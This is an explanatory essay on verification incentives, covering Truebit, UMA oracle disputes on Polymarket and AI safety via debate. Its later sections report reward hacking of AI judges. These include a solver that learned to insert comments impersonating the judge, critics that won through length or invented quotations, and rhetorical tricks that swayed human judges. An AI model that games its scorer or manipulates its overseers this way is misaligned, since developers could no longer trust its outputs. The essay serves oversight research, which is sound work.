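In the inspection game, the cheats' lost deposits covered the checkers' costs, but in Truebit the users cover them through a tax on every task. Teutsch and Reitwießner put the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, or $5 to $50 on a $1 task. The tax has to support several checkers per task, because checkers choose tasks at random and might all miss one. Even with an average of five honest checkers per task, a false answer has up to a 0.7% chance of escaping them all.

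The tax's value depends on the losses it prevents. In the example, undetected thefts cost users an average of $1.80 a claim with one checker and about $4 with ten. A $5 tax is slightly more than these losses and a $50 tax is far more, so planted errors make sense mainly where a single theft would be ruinous.

The jackpot also creates new ways to cheat. To stop people from entering twice under different names, Truebit halves the total prize for every additional challenger. An attacker can exploit this by checking honestly until she finds a planted error, then challenging it under a hundred names, which reduces everyone's prize to almost nothing. If the other checkers give up, she can submit a real fraud. Truebit's defense is to have checkers keep choosing tasks at random, whatever happened last time.

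Another attack needs no money. A solver could publish his secret number early to prove that his answer contains no planted error. Checkers would then have no jackpot to look for, so he could cheat without being caught. Under a later amendment, the system discards his answers, picks a new solver for the task by lottery, destroys half of his deposit and gives the other half to whoever reports the leak. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors their system's "Achilles' heel".

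One of Truebit's designers soon proposed dropping planted errors. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) object that a checker can't predict her income. If she expects to win a $1,000 jackpot alone but two others also challenge, the total falls to $250 and her share to $83. Their version pays two or more randomly chosen solvers to do the same task and makes each prove that they did the work separately. Someone who controls a sixth of the accounts would get both places less than 3% of the time when two solvers are chosen, and all three places less than 0.5% of the time when three are chosen.

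The remedies that Anchuri and colleagues analyse pay people simply for redoing the computation. The difficulty is that one operator can do the work once and collect under many names. They calculate that if total rewards don't fall as more names register, the number of independent operators can be at most

1 + 2d / c

where d is the cost of each extra name and c the cost of running the computation. For Arbitrum this gives two operators at the standard setting, and 29 if the system makes each name do a much longer proof. These schemes may well keep checkers awake. But they no longer depend on manipulators to fund the correctors, and honest users pay the bill whether or not anybody tries to cheat.

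### When the final ruling is a vote

A blockchain can rerun one step of a computation, but it can't check whether Ukraine has signed a treaty. For questions like that, Polymarket relies on UMA, a service whose token holders vote on disputed answers.

Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that the outcome stands if nobody disputes it within a period of two hours to two days, and that people dispute only about 1.5% of UMA proposals. If someone does dispute a proposal, token holders vote in secret, then reveal their votes, and lose some of their tokens if they voted "incorrectly".

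"Incorrectly" here means against the majority, since UMA has no other standard of truth. This usually works, because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to agree on. But a voter who is sure that the answer is "no" and that most others will vote "yes" protects her tokens by voting "yes". CoinDesk made this criticism in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*, its report on another disputed market in 2025. Secret ballots help less if voters talk beforehand, and Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them working out answers together in an online chatroom.

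Challengers have to predict the vote too. Suppose each side posts $100 and a successful challenger wins half of the proposer's bond. She gains $50 if the voters agree with her and loses $100 if they don't, so she makes money on average only if the chance that they agree is more than two in three. If she is certain of the facts but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the voters will agree, she should stay silent because she would expect to lose money by challenging.

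### The Ukraine minerals contract

In March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on a contract about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that someone proposed "yes" as the outcome although there was no qualifying agreement. Someone else challenged the proposal, as the design intends, but the voters upheld it and the contract paid out as "yes".

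CoinDesk's report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, named an account, BornTooLate.eth, that held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and voted "yes". It also found that nobody seemed to have made much money, which is odd for an attack. The challenger was right but lost, perhaps because voters were manipulating the result, following a large holder or misreading the rules.

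A deliberate attack could be very profitable. Once the true answer is clear, contracts on the wrong one cost almost nothing. Someone who bought a million of them at 2 cents each and then got the vote to favour the wrong answer would turn $20,000 into $1 million. UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than any such profit, and that a corrupt ruling would make those tokens less valuable.

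That defence is weaker if a few people already hold the tokens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Liu and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price is unrelated to what an attacker gained in a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

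Some voters also bet on the questions they decide. *The Wall Street Journal* linked at least 60% of the past year's active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In nearly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome, according to a summary by the brokerage Webull, though Polymarket told the newspaper that only 0.2% of contracts reach a vote. Having money at stake gives a voter a reason to study the evidence, which solves the problem of unpaid checkers, but also a reason to vote for the side she bet on when the evidence is against it.

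### Fewer bad proposals, the same voters

UMA's main reform after the minerals dispute was to limit who may propose an answer. Poettcker (2025) put forward a new contract for Polymarket in *UMIP-189* in July. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explained that the contract would let Polymarket restrict proposals to an approved list, while anyone could still dispute them. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, the 40 addresses first approved had been right 99.7% of the time over the previous three months, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reported that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement, which began on 5 September.

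This addresses the most common fault, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of past challenges concerned proposals made too early. It also brings back the verifier's dilemma. If a check costs $1 and the reward is $100, checking a proposal from outside the list would have earned $14.20 on average before subtracting the cost of the check. Checking one from the approved addresses would earn 30 cents, which is less than the check costs. Traders who hold the contract still have reason to check proposals, but nobody could make a living by doing so for the bonds.

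The reform did not change the vote, and *Whether Is Not When* (October 2026) still describes token holders deciding Polymarket's disputes. The sums in dispute have grown. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that a contract required. The following month, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling contracts can be manipulated.

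Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the wrong answer forfeit deposits, which compensate the traders who lost money. The system would accept a disputed market only if an attacker would have to risk at least as much money to control the vote as they could gain. It would also pay voters to examine the evidence. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, 99% of the accepted markets needed rewards of about $120 or less for this work, under the researchers' baseline costs. A challenger in the minerals case could have appealed to correct the result after losing the vote, provided that the reviewer was honest and the contract's wording was clear enough to have a right answer.

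## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Truebit settles a dispute by narrowing it to one step of a computation, which Ethereum's computers then run. The same idea could help a person supervise an AI system that knows more than she does. She may not be able to tell whether a long piece of research is sound, but another AI system could show her exactly where it goes wrong.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks one as the winner and the other loses. Developers would train both systems to win. After training, they could use the opening answers without holding a debate.

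A false answer gives the opposing system a way to win by refuting it. Debate rewards accuracy only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard whether this is true as a question for experiments. Neither system has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it's warmer. The first system replies that her passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If neither can add anything that would change her mind, Bali wins. The judge has followed a single line of argument without hearing every argument for either place, and at each turn a system had reason to attack its opponent's weakest point.

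### Narrowing a dispute to one number

A debate about prime numbers shows how this can catch a lie that the judge could not find herself. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but one system, the claimant, gives the total as 173. The rules make it split its total into the primes up to 512 and the primes above 512, and it gives 97 and 76. The upper half contains only 75 primes, so the other system, the challenger, disputes that figure. The claimant then has to split the 76 between the two halves of that range, and it gives 38 and 38. There are 38 primes from 513 to 768 but only 37 from 769 to 1,024, so the challenger disputes the count for the higher range.

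The two figures must add up to the total the claimant just defended, so if that total is false, at least one of the figures is false too. After ten rounds a single number remains, say 899, and the claimant has to maintain that it is prime. The judge divides 899 by 29 and gets 31. She has checked ten additions and one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

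Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate a theorem about how much a judge can learn from a debate. Their judge can do only polynomial-time calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, she can answer questions she can solve within that limit. With one adviser, she can also answer questions whose solutions she can check, such as a completed sudoku. With two opposing debaters and enough rounds, she can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. To answer it, the judge only has to watch one game between perfect players and count the score.

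The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always play the best possible move, and that the judge follows a fixed rule and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" reports a test of the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. When it saw six bright pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. The judge did better with evidence that a liar had helped to choose than with random evidence, although it would presumably have done better still if an honest program had chosen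 all the pixels.

Training could also fail in a way similar to the verifier's dilemma. If both systems learn to be honest, they might lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent this by having a system debate older versions of its opponent, but Irving and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed to work.

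### Flaws that neither side can find

A trader who is sure that the dam will open late can sell the contract without saying what will go wrong, but a debater has to show the judge where the argument fails. The challenger in the prime debate won because it knew which half of the range contained the error. If it had known only that 173 was too high, it would have had to guess which half to challenge.

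*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The experiments found that the dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but whose flaw neither could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

A quick test can prove that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims about factors is false, but to say which, they would have to find out roughly where a factor lies. This is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the honest one has to guess every time.

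Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest side might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof. The honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, the debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. Repeating this many times gives the debater a set of plausible claims, some of them false, that together support the false answer.

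The judge then sees one debater call a long argument sound and the other call it flawed, much as she would if the argument were honest and the critic were lying. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. In one honest physics argument, the probabilities the two debaters gave for any single step never differed by more than about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

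Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or that remain sound unless many of their steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions couldn't be justified with arguments of either kind.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain every part of the code, even though the judge might look at only one line.

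### Making the arguer bet against probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed debate so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The challenger, called the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it is right about the direction, and loses that amount if it is wrong.

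Suppose the prover's argument depends on ten claims, but one is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points one time in ten. Its average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. The prover can't gain on average unless it knows something that the estimate leaves out.

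An honest prover that knows all ten claims are true gains 10 points whichever one it picks, so doubting a sound argument lowers the estimator's score.

The full game has several levels. The prover splits its chosen claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those. These new probabilities determine whether the estimator's previous one was too high or too low. A human judgment determines this only at the lowest level. The stakes rise at each level, so an estimator that keeps its false probabilities consistent down to the lowest level loses more there than it gained earlier.

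The cost is that some correct arguments lose. The estimator can insist that exactly one of the ten claims is false without saying which. It is then only 10 points out on each claim, but completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for an honest prover whose argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each claim by at most e changes the probability of the conclusion by at most

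ρ × e

A low ρ means a stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its claims has a ρ of 10, and one that needs 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. If the prover's argument is less stable than the rules allow, the estimator may win even though the argument is correct. The prover can avoid this only by finding a more stable argument for the same answer.

Under these rules, an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover using comparable computing power. But "comparable" still includes a factor of about 8 to the power of the number of claims at each level. That is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few claims at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on which prover it faces. The main theorem in the paper's first version contained an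 error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

### Checking a sturdy argument at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules that work for the same stable arguments. The claimant splits its argument into smaller claims and says which are true. The challenger wins at once if it can show that the argument depends too heavily on individual claims. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate moves to it.

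Suppose a statistical method counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The claimant says that 66 do. If the method isn't justified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Even a challenger that knows nothing about the papers has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false claim if it chooses one of the 66 at random.

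If the claimant had said that only 50 papers supported the method, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and checking one at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The challenger would win by objecting that the argument was too sensitive to a single error.

To measure sensitivity in general, the challenger gives each claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. It makes the total weight of all the claims as small as possible, and that total is the argument's ρ. With 66 supporting papers, every set of 17 must weigh at least 1, so each paper gets 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, a single error overturns the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the argument contains enough errors to overturn its conclusion, a challenger that picks a claim with probability proportional to its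 weight has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

After d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so a liar could win most single debates. Over 300 debates on the same question, the chance of catching the lie at least once rises to about 99%. Each debate needs one human judgment, while checking the whole argument could take nearly a million judgments (99³).

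This protocol improves on the prover-estimator version in two main ways. It works for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on these arguments if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d.

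The obfuscated argument now loses, but so does an honest argument with 1,000 essential steps. The theorem makes Barnes and Christiano's conclusion precise. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when evidence is uncertain, because people should then distrust a conclusion that one mistake could overturn. The restriction is more serious in subjects such as mathematics, where one bad step can invalidate a proof.

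The theory also treats the final human judgment as correct by definition. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, an honest claimant has about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 300 debates. A single loss therefore would not prove that a claimant was dishonest, and the judge would need enough debates to compare how often honest and dishonest claimants lose.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

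Evan Hubinger proposed a variant in 2020 that replaces the judge's verdict with a forecast of it. In *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts how likely the judge is to answer "yes" after hearing the arguments. Another model looks for the argument that would move her furthest from that prediction. The predictor updates its prediction in light of the new argument, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. Developers then keep only the predictor.

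The arguer is like a trader who can influence the outcome he bets on. If the prediction is 40% and an argument would raise the judge's belief to 70%, the arguer earns 30 points by making it. If the argument was misleading and a rebuttal would lower her belief to 35%, the same arguer can then earn 35 points by giving the rebuttal. The more an argument misleads the judge, the more the arguer can earn by correcting it. Once the predictor has learned that misleading arguments get rebutted, it should predict 35% from the start, and the misleading argument will earn nothing.

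This requires an arguer that optimizes only its next move. Hubinger warns that an arguer that plans ahead might release its information in small pieces to collect more reward.

In the dam example, rigging the settlement made the price a forecast of the rigging. Here the settlement is the judge's belief, which the arguer is supposed to change. The prediction will be accurate about the dam only if the judge's final belief is accurate. If she finds a false argument more convincing than any rebuttal, nobody can earn a reward by correcting her. Hubinger accepts this and hopes that letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself will expose more lies.

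A reader of the post objected that market making is also harder for the judge, because she has to reach the right answer herself from the arguments she has read, while in a debate she only has to decide which side is winning one line of argument. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) recommends market making between language models to replace a contest of persuasion with a balance of incentives, but in Hubinger's version, at least, those incentives still depend on what persuades the judge.

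### How well people and AI models judge debates

Early experiments with human judges had conflicting results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a story, but a 2023 experiment with the same set of questions found that debate did help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the later researchers attributed the difference to their setup, in which debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could question the debaters, and she couldn't read any of the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that results have been less consistent when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge.

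Carro and colleagues studied 507 people in five conditions. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers told one copy to defend a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the two statements before and after the debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the general subject.

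The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, true or false, and the judge can ask it questions.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each), but the small fall after consultancy is not. The voting results come from regrouping the answers of people in the debate and discussion conditions, so they aren't a separate experiment.

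The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages for single judges correspond to 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed after the debate, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The final scores for debate and consultancy are close enough that chance could explain the difference. There is therefore reasonable evidence that debate corrected people, but weaker evidence that it left them well informed.

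Weighting votes by confidence probably helped because confident judges were right more often. Among people who had seen a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A market similarly gives more weight to people who bet more. But these judges risked nothing by claiming to be sure, so a manipulator who got onto the panel could claim 100.

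Talking in small groups after the debate did not make people more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

For AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. These are the results for judges that the researchers had not given any particular belief:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
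| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges probably knew the facts already, so debate could not help them much. Carro and colleagues also told some models to adopt a true or false belief before the debate. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to keep its assigned belief.

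Panels of AI judges did better only when their members differed. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of identical copies, a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Seven judges drawn from different models improved their accuracy from 58% to 64% by discussing the case. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement.

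These experiments don't show whether a liar makes the verdict more accurate. To test that, the researchers would have to compare debates with sessions in which the judge hears only the adviser defending the truth, but their headline figure for consultancy combines honest and dishonest advisers. The human results suggest that having an opponent helps when someone may be lying.

### Rhetorical tricks that the opponent could not answer

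Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes by changing how it argues. They had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the two suspects.

In most of the debates, one side used a trick aimed at a known weakness in human judgment. It repeated an early point so the reader would remember it, argued at greater length, used faulty logic, or wrote in professional jargon. In some debates this was the side accusing the culprit, and in others it was the side accusing the innocent suspect.

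On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, which may not be purely due to style, since the researchers gave the longer side an extra supporting reason.

The tricks helped both true and false accusations. If the two sides used them equally well, much of the effect might cancel out. The tricks would do the most harm if dishonest debaters used them more than honest ones, which is plausible because an honest debater can rely on the evidence.

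The main limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues created each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's arguments and rebuttal in an ordinary debate. They left the other side's turns unchanged, so its rebuttal answered an argument that the reader never saw. This isolates the effect of the trick, but it also removes the opponent's reply, which is the part of debate that is supposed to defeat the trick.

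The researchers had six AI models judge every manipulated debate and kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and a random attempt might have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that worked, and would have far more practice.

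The results suggest that an opponent's reply could have helped. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They may have spotted the trick because they already doubted that side, so this doesn't prove that exposing it would change votes. But fewer than a third of the judges noticed the trick on their own, so an opponent could have pointed it out to the rest.

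Readers who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. An opponent could try to direct the judge's attention to such evidence, but the readers who looked for it may already have been better judges.

Speaking order was associated with a bigger difference in accuracy than the tricks were. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in only two stories, which may have been easier to solve. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

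A direct test would let the opponent read the manipulated argument before replying, and reward the opponent for winning. Some judges would see those debates, and others would see debates on the same stories without tricks. If the liar loses more votes when a trick is exposed than the trick gains, verdicts would be more accurate with manipulation than without. Neither experiment tested this, and both used debaters that followed instructions rather than debaters that had learned from thousands of verdicts what persuades a judge.

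## Training AI models by debate before a weaker AI judge

A model trained on a judge's verdicts gets thousands of chances to learn what persuades that judge. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A program can score arithmetic against an answer key, but essays and research plans have no key, so developers often use a second AI model to score them.

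### Learning the judge's mistakes

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example. A small model in training correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a larger model, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

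At the start of training, this judge accepted 22% of the small model's wrong answers. Later it accepted 54%, while the model's accuracy on new problems stayed at 61%. When Wang rewarded the model for truly correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it had been capable of improving.

A model can learn to game a judge without anyone intending it. Some AI judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) made a model sometimes give such empty answers, then trained it with several judges. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. At 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards a step. In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first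 to do so had the highest product. Tricks took hold only on hard problems, where the trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

### An opponent with a reason to expose the trick

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the debate game could prevent this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two roles. The solver answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and argues against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right.

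The researchers froze the judge, so it never learned from its mistakes. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. This setup imitates a future in which an older model supervises a newer one. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

The judge votes on each solution eight times, independently. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the remaining share. Suppose the judge would accept the answer of 31 pictures in all eight votes, which would give the solver 1 and the critic 0. If the critic points out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, and only two votes still favour the solver, the solver earns 0.25 and the critic 0.75. The more votes a trick would win, the more the critic can gain by exposing it, much as traders in the dam market earn more by correcting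 a bigger pricing error.

Unlike that corrector's reward, the critic's reward depends on the judge it is trying to persuade, so it gets the same 0.75 whether it corrects the solver's wrong answer or manipulates the judge into rejecting a right one.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and allow it to lie, because developers will discard everything except the solver's first answer after training. They care whether that answer becomes more accurate.

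### Measuring the judge

To follow the judge's accuracy, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the right answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Here are three invented judges, each looking at 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

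| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

The solver's average reward rises from 0.72 in the first row to 0.96 in the second, although its answers are no better. A judge that accepted every answer would be correct 70% of the time, so the second judge's percentage of correct verdicts looks tolerable despite the judge's leniency. The MCC reveals this problem because it falls when a judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh.

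### What the critic changed

When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The rate of impersonation reached about 90% by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly 100% by 60%. The judge's written assessments also became careless, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

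With a critic, the MCC stayed high for much longer, and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak. The solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not start using impersonation.

At its best, the solver trained with a critic answered 74.74% of new problems correctly, compared with 72.63% for the solver trained on the judge alone. A solver that Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers reached 77.30%. The critic therefore recovered

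(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67

or about 45% of what the developers lost by relying on the judge. That percentage depends heavily on the figure for true answers, which comes from a single training run. If the real peak were 75.85%, the low end of the range the researchers give, the same two-point gain would be 66% of the gap.

They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. In any case, staying near the peak matters more than having a peak two points higher, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when training has reached the peak and should stop.

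Some of the difference may be due to slower learning. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, by three quarters. Only half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the solver's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then stayed high. A solver trained alone at the lower learning rate would make a fairer comparison.

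Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and the solver peaked at a similar level to before, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than defending a deliberate mistake. The test was mild because training can remove an instruction more easily than a habit.

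### A critic that won by length

These results depend on a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. A solver that loses whether its answer is right or wrong gets no training signal favoring right answers.

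Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with larger penalties for going further over the limit. The critic could reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. The researchers regard a hacked judge as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

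A word limit also keeps out useful explanations. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker model, and a critic that can't explain it within the limit has to make a simpler argument instead.

Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only real flaws made no lasting difference. At first it often conceded, but by late in training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

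In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, which showed that its main difficulty was persuading the judge.

### When the judge is weaker still

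The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer check much for itself. The solver trained without a critic hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With that rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic. Adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge further.

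In the transcripts with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver or accused it of misreading the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the solver's rebuttal.

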